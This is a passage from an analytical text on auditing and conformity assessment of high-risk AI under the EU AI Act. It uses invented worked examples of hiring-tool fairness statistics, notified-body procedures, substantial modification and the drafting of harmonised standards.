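Even with full access, the auditor has to decide what to measure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices in judging whether a system has the "appropriate" accuracy the Act requires: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and where to set the pass mark. Its example is software that detects skin cancer, but the same choices arise in hiring.

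In the invented example below, experienced recruiters have judged 1,000 past applicants as qualified or unqualified, and the auditor has run the hiring tool on the same people.

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Qualified, according to the recruiters | 150 | 120 | 270 |
| Shortlisted by the tool | 150 | 115 | 265 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 105 | 84 | 189 |
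| Unqualified and rejected | 305 | 349 | 654 |

The tool agreed with the recruiters on 189 + 654 = 843 applicants, so its accuracy is 84.3%, and it passes if the pass mark is 80%. But a tool that rejected everybody would score 73%, because 73% of applicants were unqualified. Recall, the share of qualified applicants that the tool finds, is only 189 / 270 = 70%, so the tool fails if the same pass mark applies to recall. Missing 30% of good applicants might not bother a busy recruiter who has a strong shortlist, but it would matter to those applicants. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues stress that choosing a metric means deciding which mistakes matter most.

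**Margin of error.** Another 1,000 applicants would give slightly different figures. For a share p measured on n people, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving it takes four times as many people. The margin is 2.3 percentage points for accuracy, measured on all 1,000 applicants, and 5.5 points for recall, measured only on the 270 who were qualified. Neither margin is large enough to change the verdicts above.

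The tool shortlists 30% of men and 23% of women. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes the main American test, the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is 77% of the men's (23 / 30 = 0.77), so the tool fails this test, but the AI Act sets no such threshold.

Another common criterion, equal opportunity, compares only the qualified applicants. The tool shortlists 70% of qualified men (105 of 150) and 70% of qualified women (84 of 120), so there is no gap on this criterion. The two results differ because the recruiters judged fewer women to be qualified. If the recruiters were biased, the equal-opportunity result is misleading, and more data labelled by the same recruiters would not expose this.

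**Burden of proof.** The 95% interval for the ratio of 0.77 runs from about 0.62 to 0.94. It includes 0.8, so the sample does not settle whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption. The evidence here is too weak to prove either compliance or a violation, so the tool passes if the auditor presumes that it complies and fails if the vendor has to prove it. The AI Act requires providers to demonstrate conformity, which suggests that the vendor has to prove compliance, although an authority seeking to fine a vendor would presumably have to prove a violation.

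As with the paired CVs, the verdict also depends on whether the criterion allows some gap. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether a gap exceeds a limit fixed in advance. In the example, the gap is 7 points, give or take 5.5, so the auditor can be fairly confident that a gap exists, but not that it exceeds, say, 5 points.

**Sample size.** If the selection rates stayed at 30% for men and 23% for women, the auditor would need about 12,000 of each before the whole interval fell below 0.8. If the tool shortlisted only 18% of women, about 320 of each would be enough. An auditor can therefore prove a large disparity with a few hundred test cases, but may be unable to prove a borderline one if the vendor has only a few thousand.

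An audit may be unable to prove anything about a small minority. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a result must be to count as evidence for a group of a given size. In its example, the tool rejects 73.5% of all applicants. At that rate, it would reject all nine applicants from a minority by chance about 6% of the time. That is not significant at the usual 5% level, so the auditor would need at least ten applicants from that minority.

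Borderline fairness verdicts can also change when the same model runs under different numerical settings, such as lower-precision arithmetic. In one comparison in *Same Model, Different People* (2026), where the limit was a gap of 0.05, 6 of the 17 pass-fail verdicts whose interval contained the limit changed, while none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did. An auditor should therefore report the interval as well as the verdict, and record the settings.

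**The customer's cut-off.** The result also depends on the cut-off score, which the customer sets. Suppose the supermarket chain lowers the score that applicants need, and the tool now shortlists 60% of men and 53% of women. The gap is still 7 points, but the ratio of the two rates has risen to 0.88, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule. An audit at one cut-off is therefore weak evidence of how the tool will perform for a customer that uses another.

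### Objections to giving auditors access

Vendors worry most about trade secrets. A hiring model may be a small company's only valuable asset, and an auditor who works for several clients could leak it. That risk justifies controlling who sees the evidence, but not withholding it from everyone. The Act requires authorities to respect confidentiality, and an auditor can measure accuracy and selection rates without seeing the code. Restricting the evidence disadvantages researchers and rejected applicants, who get no comparable access under the Act.

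Security is a related concern, since each additional copy of a model's weights gives thieves another chance to steal them. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises or through a restricted connection. I would take this objection seriously for a powerful general-purpose model, but the loss from a stolen CV screener would be mostly commercial.

Privacy is harder to protect, because the test data are real people's CVs. If the company runs the auditor's test and returns only totals, the CVs stay with the company, but the evidence is only as trustworthy as the company. Secure hardware that certifies which program ran on which data would help, and would earn the top grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, but it would not show whether the company had left awkward cases out of the data.

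The last objection is that models change, so an audit may describe a product that no longer exists. The technical documentation must identify the version and describe relevant changes, so an auditor can at least tell when a result is out of date. Cen and Alur reply that a query-based test does not depend on the system's internals, so the auditor can run it again after each update.

That works well for accuracy, but measuring fairness this way can require a large sample. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) examines how reliably an auditor can compare group disparities before and after an update. One of its configurations needs 500 people with the relevant outcome in one group and 2,000 in the other, in every period. If the outcome is being qualified, the rates in the example above mean testing about 2,100 women and 6,700 men each time. A national supermarket chain might have that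 many applicants between updates, but a vendor whose customers are small firms probably would not.

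## Conformity assessment of high-risk systems, step by step

The tests on the hiring tool have legal effect only as part of a conformity assessment. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, who carries out that assessment depends mainly on why the system is high-risk. For biometric systems and some products, it also depends on whether the provider has followed harmonised standards.

### Who assesses what

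| System | Procedure | Who decides whether it conforms |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as a CV screener | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
| Biometric system, relevant standards applied in full | Annex VI or third-party assessment (Annex VII), as the provider prefers | The provider or a notified body |
| Biometric system, standards missing or not applied in full | Annex VII | A notified body |
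| Biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, where Annex VII applies | Annex VII | The market surveillance authority |
| AI in a product under Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added | Usually a notified body, but the manufacturer if that law allows it and standards cover all the requirements |
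| AI in a product under Section B of Annex I, such as a car | The product's own law only | Whoever that law names |
| System under AI Office supervision that needs third-party assessment | The procedure that would otherwise apply | A notified body acting for the Commission |

Providers of biometric systems may carry out their own conformity assessment only if they follow standards. Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024), an unofficial copy of the article, lists the cases in which they lose that right. They must use a notified body if no standard exists or if they have applied only part of one. Common specifications, which the Commission can adopt where suitable standards are missing, count in the same way. A company that uses its own test method therefore has to pay for an outside assessor, even if its method is stricter than the standard.

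The police route applies only to biometrics, so a vendor that sells police software for judging how reliable a piece of evidence is assesses that software itself. If a police force buys a face-recognition system, the market surveillance authority, often the data protection authority, acts as the notified body. The same authority supervises the system afterwards, so it may later have to conclude that its own assessment was wrong.

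The 2026 amendment added a route, in Article 75(1e), for systems that the AI Office supervises. These are most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. If such a system needs third-party assessment, the Commission is responsible for it and must entrust the work to a notified body. The provider applies to the Commission but pays the notified body directly. The Commission apparently also chooses the notified body, which the provider normally does, and it can withdraw the work immediately if the body does it badly. The route will probably be narrow, covering mainly biometrics, because national authorities still supervise most AI in products.

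### Internal control

Under Annex VI, the provider carries out three checks itself. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, which lists the procedures such a system must cover. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems. It also verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the AI system after the sale match that documentation.

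For the vendor of the hiring tool, the first check covers matters such as who approves a new release, how staff manage training data and how the company reports serious incidents. In the second check, the vendor compares its test results with the thresholds it set earlier. The *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025), from the privacy think tank FPF, breaks this check into questions, such as whether the provider used high-quality datasets for training and testing. The third check should catch a vendor that ran its bias test on version 3 and is about to sell version 4.

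Annex VI does not set a minimum amount of testing or require the checker to be independent of the team that built the system. One vendor might let its compliance department block a release, while another has the lead developer fill in a checklist. Both can sign the same declaration and apply the same CE mark, and a customer could not tell from the paperwork which process a vendor used.

Another weakness, according to Jacobs and colleagues, is that internal control happens only once. The vendor has to keep monitoring its tool after the sale, but Annex VI has no equivalent of the repeat audits in Annex VII. If the vendor stops following its own procedures in the second year, there is no scheduled check that might reveal it.

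The amendment lets small and medium-sized enterprises meet some elements of the quality management system in a simplified way, provided they have no partner or linked enterprises. Previously, only microenterprises could do this.

### Third-party assessment of a voice-analysis system

Suppose a company sells call-centre software that analyses callers' voices and flags those who sound angry. This is emotion recognition, one of the biometric uses in Annex III. The software ignores employees' voices because inferring their emotions would break the ban on emotion recognition at work. The company has applied only some of the relevant standards, so it must go to a notified body. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the procedure that follows.

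The company first chooses a notified body whose designation covers emotion recognition and audio data. It submits the documents for its quality management system, a list of all the AI systems covered by it, and the technical documentation for each. It must also declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, which stops it from applying to several at once and using the most favourable decision. It could still apply to another body after a refusal, but notified bodies must inform one another of the certificates they refuse.

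The notified body audits the quality management system against Article 17 and gives the company a decision with reasons. For example, it might find a sensible written procedure for approving releases but no record that anyone approved the last two. The company would have to fix this before getting approval. It must also report any later changes to its procedures.

The company then applies separately for an assessment of the voice software's technical documentation. The assessor can get full access to the training, validation and test data, including remotely, as far as its task requires. It can also demand more evidence or more tests. If it is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must run adequate tests of its own.

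In this invented case, the company reports that its software wrongly flags 12% of calm callers as angry. The assessor notices that the training data include very few non-native speakers, so it tests the software on 400 recordings of calm native speakers and 400 of calm non-native speakers. The software wrongly flags 48 of the native speakers (12%) and 80 of the non-native speakers (20%). The gap of 8 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

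The assessor did not need the model itself to find this. Annex VII makes access to the model a last resort, available only if three conditions hold:

- The access is necessary to judge whether the system conforms.
- The assessor has exhausted all other reasonable means, and they have proved insufficient.
- The assessor makes a request that gives its reasons.

Even then, trade secret and intellectual property law applies. This restriction may matter less than it seems, because the best tool in the AuditBench experiments worked by querying the model. It matters more when the claim concerns the system's internals, such as a claim that the software does not use the caller's phone number as an input.

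The notified body refuses the certificate because of the training data and must explain what was wrong with the data. The company then has to retrain the model before applying for a new assessment. It can also appeal the refusal through the procedure that Article 44 requires. The company collects more recordings, retrains the model and passes. The certificate identifies the system, gives the conclusions of the examination and states any conditions on its validity.

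Annex VII contains no pass marks, so it is less clear how large a gap should lead to a refusal. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether a gap of 8 points is too large. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, a planned standard called prEN 18285 would give assessors common phases and checkpoints and specify the types of evidence for each requirement. That would make assessments more consistent, although assessors could still judge the same evidence differently.

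After certification, the notified body carries out periodic audits to check that the company still applies its quality management system. It can visit the premises where the company develops and tests the software, and retest the certified system. Annex VII does not say how often these audits must happen. The audit report goes to the company, so callers whom the software misjudges will not normally see it.

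### The product route: an MRI tool

The maker of the MRI-analysis tool instead follows the Medical Devices Regulation, which sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III and has its own procedures in place of the general modules A to H. The assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. Software that informs a diagnosis belongs in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

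The maker applies to a notified body for medical devices. It can add the AI-related procedures to its existing quality management system, so the same auditors can look at both. They examine the usual evidence that the device is safe and works, as well as the AI evidence, such as whether the training scans came from more than one brand of scanner. Like the assessor of the voice software, they have the right to access the data, to have extra tests done and, as a last resort, to access the model. If the tool passes, the maker gets a medical-device certificate based on an assessment that also covered the AI requirements.

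The amendment closed a gap in the original Act, under which an audit of the quality management system depended on the product's own law. Jacobs and colleagues found that several product laws allow procedures without such an audit. In one, the assessor examines a specimen of the product and the manufacturer then vouches that later units match it. That may be adequate for a pressure vessel, but an assessor learns little from it about how a company will handle a model that performs worse on next year's patients.

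The Commission's 2025 draft amendment would have added the audit but dropped the rules on examining the technical documentation and testing the system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would create the opposite problem, because under some product laws an assessor could then approve the organisation without assessing the AI. The final text requires the audit as well as the examination and testing.

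The article also leaves it unclear who should audit the quality management system when a manufacturer, such as a toy maker, lawfully assesses its own product. Manufacturers whose product law lets them rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body keep that option, provided they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. But the article also applies the Annex VII provisions on auditing the quality management system, which assume that a notified body will do it. The most natural reading is that the manufacturer does the audit alone, since the text so explicitly protects its choice of procedure.

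Some systems fall under both a product law and Annex III. For example, software that ranks emergency patients by urgency can be a medical device, and Annex III lists emergency triage. As an Annex III system, it would go through internal control, but under the amendment the product route governs, so the provider normally has to go through a notified body. The rule can therefore increase outside scrutiny, although legislators presented it as a clarification.

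The rule makes less difference for a toy that recognises emotions, because both the biometric route and the toy route allow self-assessment only if the maker has applied standards that cover all the AI requirements.

Jacobs and colleagues describe an odd exception in the product route, under which most custom-made medical devices need no notified body, even when they belong to a high-risk device class. Because of this exemption, AI in these devices also falls outside the AI Act's high-risk class. Software made for a single patient could therefore inform life-or-death decisions without undergoing outside assessment or meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. The medical-device rules protect patients in other ways, but they were not designed for AI.

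The AI part of product assessments may also shrink. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act requirements it will limit because the law covering a product already protects people at least as well.

### Declaration, CE mark, registration and expiry

Both companies now sign an EU declaration of conformity. A product that falls under several EU laws gets a single declaration covering all of them, which names the notified body and identifies the certificate. The CE mark can be digital if the system exists only as software. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. Checking for this number is the quickest way for a buyer to see whether an outsider took part. Of the two products here, only the voice software has one.

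The voice-software company also has to register its product in the EU database before selling it. This duty covers only Annex III systems, so the maker of the MRI tool is exempt. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers, and those for police and border control go into a non-public part of the EU database.

Certificates last up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for AI in products. The notified body can renew them for further periods up to the same limits after a reassessment. If the body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem in time.

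A self-assessment produces no certificate, so it has no expiry date. The vendor of the hiring tool must keep its declaration up to date, but could sell the tool for ten years without a new assessment if the tool is never substantially modified.

### When a change requires a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", whether the provider goes on to sell the modified system or an existing customer keeps using it. Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after the sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

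*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that bought a tool for ranking job applicants. The retailer starts using it to evaluate current employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the initial assessment did not anticipate any of these changes, they are very likely a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the provider of the modified tool and have to assess it.

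CERRE also describes smaller changes that are harder to judge:

- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level jobs.
- It retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using settings that the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one.

The last of these seems the most likely to need a new assessment, because a new model can change the tool's errors in ways that the old tests did not measure. But the size of the technical change is a poor guide to whether a new assessment is needed. Changing the cut-off alters no code, yet it can change whether the tool passes the four-fifths rule, as the earlier example showed. That change is planned if the vendor tested the whole range of settings in advance, but this is harder to argue if it tested only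 the default.

Providers can therefore choose how much to cover in the first assessment. Testing many settings and job types costs more at the start, but the provider can later make the changes those tests covered without another assessment. Covering only one narrow use saves money but leaves customers with more of the risk.

If a system keeps learning after it is sold, the provider can describe future changes in the technical documentation and assess them in advance. Those changes then do not count as substantial modifications. The description has to be specific enough for someone to tell when the system has changed beyond what was described.

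Suppose the plan for the hiring tool allows monthly retraining as long as recall stays within 2 percentage points of the 70% measured at the first assessment. Each retraining lowers recall by half a point. The first four retrained versions stay within the plan, but the fifth, at 67.5%, does not. The vendor then has to check whether the tool still meets the accuracy requirement, and if compliance is affected, the tool needs a new assessment. A vendor that compared each version only with the previous one would see only half-point drops and might keep retraining without ever making this check.

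It would also need enough data to detect the problem. The earlier test measured recall with a margin of error of 5.5 points, so it could easily miss a 2-point fall. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 2,000 qualified applicants.

Who evaluates a change to a system depends on how the system was first assessed. The voice-software company must tell its notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The vendor of the hiring tool decides alone whether a change needs a new assessment, and it has less work to do if it concludes that the change is minor.

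Changing one system can also cause problems in another that nobody has modified. In another of CERRE's scenarios, a hospital uses a system that scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second vendor's system uses that score to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The first vendor recalibrates its model under a plan it declared in advance, and the model's predictions improve. But the alarm system was validated on scores with a different scale, so it may now miss deteriorating patients. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, but the combination has become more dangerous, and assessing each system separately would not reveal this.

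Some researchers want a clearer test of whether an updated system is still the same one. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital triage system that the provider retrains every night for about a month during an outbreak. The provider also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, and the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable, but many clinicians think the system is no longer the same one.

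Ferrario argues that a system remains the same only if it keeps its function, the requirements that define its proper working, and how well it meets them. The triage system would count as new under this test unless the provider had planned the changes. The test usefully covers more than accuracy, but taken strictly it would also make a system new whenever it improved, which goes further than the Act does.

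AI agents are harder still to assess because they plan their own steps, use other software to carry them out, and can drift in their behaviour as they adapt to feedback. In *AI Agents under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This seems right, since a provider that cannot trace how its agent has changed cannot show that the changes stayed within what it had planned. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

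### Should providers assess themselves?

The official case for self-assessment is that there are too few assessors, and the shortage could be large. If each of 5,000 systems took an assessor 40 working days, the first round would keep about 900 assessors busy for a year. Few people understand both machine learning and a field such as recruitment, and AI companies compete to hire them. A rushed assessment by someone who does not understand the system may be worse than none, because customers would trust the certificate without good reason.

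However, the supply of assessors also depends on demand. Certification companies have little reason to train experts in hiring software while the law doesn't require third-party assessment of it. If lawmakers wait for enough assessors before adding that requirement, they could wait indefinitely.

Cost is the other common objection. The most useful estimates come from a 2021 study by the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone for the Commission. In its proposal for the Act, the Commission put verification at €3,000 to €7,500 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 2% to 4% of its value. Meeting the requirements would cost another €6,000 to €7,000. The study estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

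If those figures are roughly right, the assessor's fee is a small part of the total cost. The Act requires a quality management system on both routes, so a vendor that assesses itself still has to pay for one. But the estimates predate the final law and the standards. An assessor that has to collect its own test data, as in the voice example, could charge far more than €7,500, and delays also cost money.

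BAUER GROUP's draft policy, *Third-Party Conformity Assessment*, treats any system that needs assessment under Annex VII as an automatic "No-Go for the EU market", citing the effort involved. One draft policy is weak evidence about companies in general, but it suggests that mandatory assessment would keep some products out of Europe, including some that would have passed.

Defenders of self-assessment can also argue that providers know their systems best and have to pay for their mistakes. A CE mark does not protect a company from product liability, as Jacobs and colleagues note. This argument works fairly well for a gas boiler, because everyone knows if it explodes and investigators can look for the cause. It works less well for the hiring tool, because a qualified woman it rejects usually learns only that she did not get an interview and has little reason to suspect the software.

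When a vendor judges the evidence for its own product, the conflict of interest is more serious in hiring than in most of the product sectors from which the EU took its model, because the people the product might harm are poorly placed to catch the vendor's mistakes. If a notified body were involved, someone who did not build the product and whose salary does not depend on its sales would review the evidence. Some conflict would remain, because the vendor would be paying the notified body.

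Third-party assessment under Annex VII may become rarer as harmonised standards for biometrics become available, because providers that apply them in full can switch to internal control. The Commission could make it more common by using its power under Article 43(6) to extend Annex VII to the other seven areas, but it has not done so yet. It would first have to consider how well internal control prevents harm, and there will be no real evidence on that until some time after the rules for these systems start to apply in December 2027.

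The Commission could impose only part of the procedure, because the power also covers "parts thereof". It could leave the first assessment of the hiring tool to its vendor and add only periodic outside audits of the quality management system. This would need far fewer assessors than certifying every system before sale, and auditors would at least check whether the vendor still follows its written procedures.

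## The technical standards auditors check against

The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, but an assessor cannot tell from that requirement alone whether a hiring tool that misses 30% of qualified applicants should pass. The EU relies on harmonised standards to turn such wording into criteria an assessor can check. The first one for the AI Act took effect in October 2026, but it covers how a provider runs its organisation and leaves accuracy to a later standard.

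### From legal wording to a usable test

The process begins when the Commission sends a standardisation request to one or more European standards organisations. For AI, it chose CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are the national standards organisations. They had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts from industry, society and academia join by applying through their national standards organisation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

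The European Commission described the later steps in a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. JTC 21's experts write the drafts by consensus. Seven Commission officials observe the work and explain the law, but they do not vote or draft. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national body, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote.

The Commission assesses the adopted standard against a checklist it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under the checklist, for example, tests should be reproducible and the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal. Following the standard gives a presumption of conformity only after this publication. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, in which case the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict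 or withdraw the reference.

Suppose a future standard on accuracy required the hiring vendor to report recall as well as overall accuracy, with a margin of error of at most 3 percentage points. At a recall of 70%, meeting that margin would take a test on about 900 qualified applicants, so the earlier test on 270 would be too small even if the tool were good. An assessor could check whether the vendor had done this, but couldn't say whether 70% was enough unless the standard set a minimum. JTC 21 organises its drafts by topic, such as bias or logging, and no single minimum would suit exam scoring, recruitment and tumour detection. The standards will probably leave the provider to choose a figure and justify it.

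According to the European Commission's FAQ, the presumption also puts the burden of proof on the authorities, who must show that a system following a harmonised standard does not conform. If the vendor followed a harmonised standard on bias, and an authority's evidence was too weak to settle whether the tool discriminated, the vendor would win.

If standards are late or inadequate, for example because they do not sufficiently address fundamental rights, the Commission can write "common specifications" under Article 41. These give the same presumption of conformity as standards, but a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning any. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved deficient. Guidance would help providers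 but would not give them the presumption of conformity.

### EN 18286: how the provider runs its organisation

According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026, the standard on quality management systems, on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published the standard's reference through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the publication on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es.

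The standard sets requirements for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system, and applies to AI providers in any sector. It supports Article 17 of the Act. BSI lists the activities the system must cover, including design, data management, risk management, testing, technical documentation, monitoring after the sale and change management.

Compliance with EN 18286 does not show that a provider's AI system is good. A hiring vendor could have a careful procedure for setting accuracy thresholds, follow it exactly, and still set the threshold for recall at only 60%. An auditor could largely check compliance without running the AI, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect when it says that "this standard changes everything".

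The legal effect of prEN 18286 is also in some doubt. The European Commission's 2025 standardisation request describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, wrote only that the standard would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17. The Commission evidently thinks a standard can do this, because it considered whether an international standard would qualify.

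### Where the other standards stand

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives the status of most drafts as of 10 July. In the table, "prEN" marks a draft European standard. The topics follow the list by Nannini and colleagues.

| Standard | Topic | AI Act article | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | In force since October 2026 |
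| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12 to 14 | Public consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | With the Commission in July, consultation planned for September |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | 10 | With the Commission in July, consultation planned for September |
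| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Working draft in January 2026, not on the July list |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | Planned, not on the July list |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision | Supporting standard | Consultation finished, revision before a new vote |
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | Supporting standard | Public consultation until 16 July 2026 |

JTC 21 is also preparing European versions of international standards on system logging and on the evaluation of language software. The standard that should explain what "appropriate" accuracy means seems to be among the furthest behind, along with the standards on bias and data, which matter most to rejected applicants.

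EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the other standards will take. Its public enquiry ended in January 2026, and its reference appeared about nine months later, in October. At the same pace, the risk management standard would take effect around the end of April 2027. If the consultations on bias and data started in September and ran for three months, those standards would follow around September 2027. Providers would then have about three months before the rules for Annex III systems apply.

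Nannini and colleagues report that, to speed up its work, CEN-CENELEC will publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote, without the usual second vote, and that it aimed to finish by the end of 2026. That target looks hard to meet for drafts that were not due to enter consultation until September. Skipping the second vote also leaves less room to act on public comments.

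### Why an ISO certificate is not enough

Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 for how an organisation manages its AI. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that these requirements include impartiality. A certificate from a body that meets ISO/IEC 42006 therefore gives a buyer some reason to trust that the certifier did its job properly, but little information about whether the AI system is lawful.

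The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act, citing "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a hiring vendor could insure itself against bias lawsuits, which would reduce its own risk but not the harm to women its tool unfairly rejects.

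ISO/IEC 42001 also makes organisations assess how their AI affects individuals and society, so a company that has done this work can probably reuse much of it for EN 18286. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, and it covers an organisation's management rather than a particular product. A vendor could hold one while selling a tool whose accuracy nobody has measured on women. A certificate under EN 18286 would also cover management, so it would not prove that a system meets Articles 9 to 15.

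### Why the standards were late

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act appeared in the Official Journal, so the experts had to draft them while the law was still changing. CEN and CENELEC had until April 2025 to finish, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. That spring the Commission issued a new request based on the final law, with a new deadline.

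In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. They found faults in the technical requirements' level of detail, in the standards' structure and scope, and in how the standards fitted together. Fixing such faults takes time in a committee that works by consensus.

According to recital 2 of the EU amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, the delay in standards helped make compliance more burdensome than expected. Without standards, each provider would have had to decide for itself what "appropriate" meant and defend its answer.

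The Commission had first proposed a more flexible postponement. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the high-risk rules would apply only once the necessary standards and other support tools were in place. The plan also set latest possible dates, which legislators kept while dropping the link to standards. This was probably wise, because AI providers sit on the committee that writes the standards, and the link would have given them a reason to work slowly. But the rules will now start on the fixed dates even if the standards on bias and accuracy are still missing.

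The EU also plans to issue a new request for joint standards that cover the AI Act and product law. The maker of the MRI tool could then follow one set of tests for its scans and software instead of reconciling a medical-device standard with an AI standard.

### Should a private committee decide these questions?

Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates and campaigns against corporate lobbying, objects that private bodies are writing what amounts to EU law without publishing minutes or a list of participants. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says transparency is a key principle of standard-setting and part of CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct. But under the same code, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal other participants' identity or affiliation without consent. An earlier issue of ETUC's newsletter,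 which is meant to keep outsiders informed, says all ongoing projects are confidential.

The two sides disagree about who sits on the committee. The group counted 143 members and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% civil society, according to an anonymous summary, *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The European Commission cites a JTC 21 questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Consultants may explain part of the gap, since the group counted them with companies and some may have described themselves as independent. Both figures are hard to check because even CEN-CENELEC's internal platform shows no affiliation for an expert except the national body that appointed them.

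Cost is another barrier. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. Eight standards at that price would cost about €1,200, which a vendor can easily afford but is a lot for a rejected applicant who wants to know what requirements the tool had to meet. The Court of Justice eased this problem in 2024 by ruling in *Public.Resource.Org* that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose them, but argues that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions.

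The Commission's main defence is that writing technical standards takes technical experts, many of whom work in industry. It adds that anyone can comment during the public enquiry and that civil society takes part in the drafting. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, the European consumer body, helped with EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000, though these sums cover all kinds of standards. The Commission concedes that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

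The argument from expertise is convincing for technical questions but weak for questions about fairness. Working out how many applicants a test needs to detect a gap of 5 percentage points between men and women takes statistical training. But an engineer has no special authority to say whether that gap is acceptable. If the committee's standards leave such limits to providers, the company selling the tool decides how large a gap is acceptable.

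The need for expertise also does not justify secrecy about who the experts are. The Commission refuses to apply its own expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21 because they would exclude AI providers. That is a fair point, but publishing each expert's employer would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission says only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. Selling standards may depend on keeping the texts behind a paywall, but a list of employers seems unlikely to hurt sales.

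### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. She opened an inquiry in September 2025. In a letter of 30 April 2026, she asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026).

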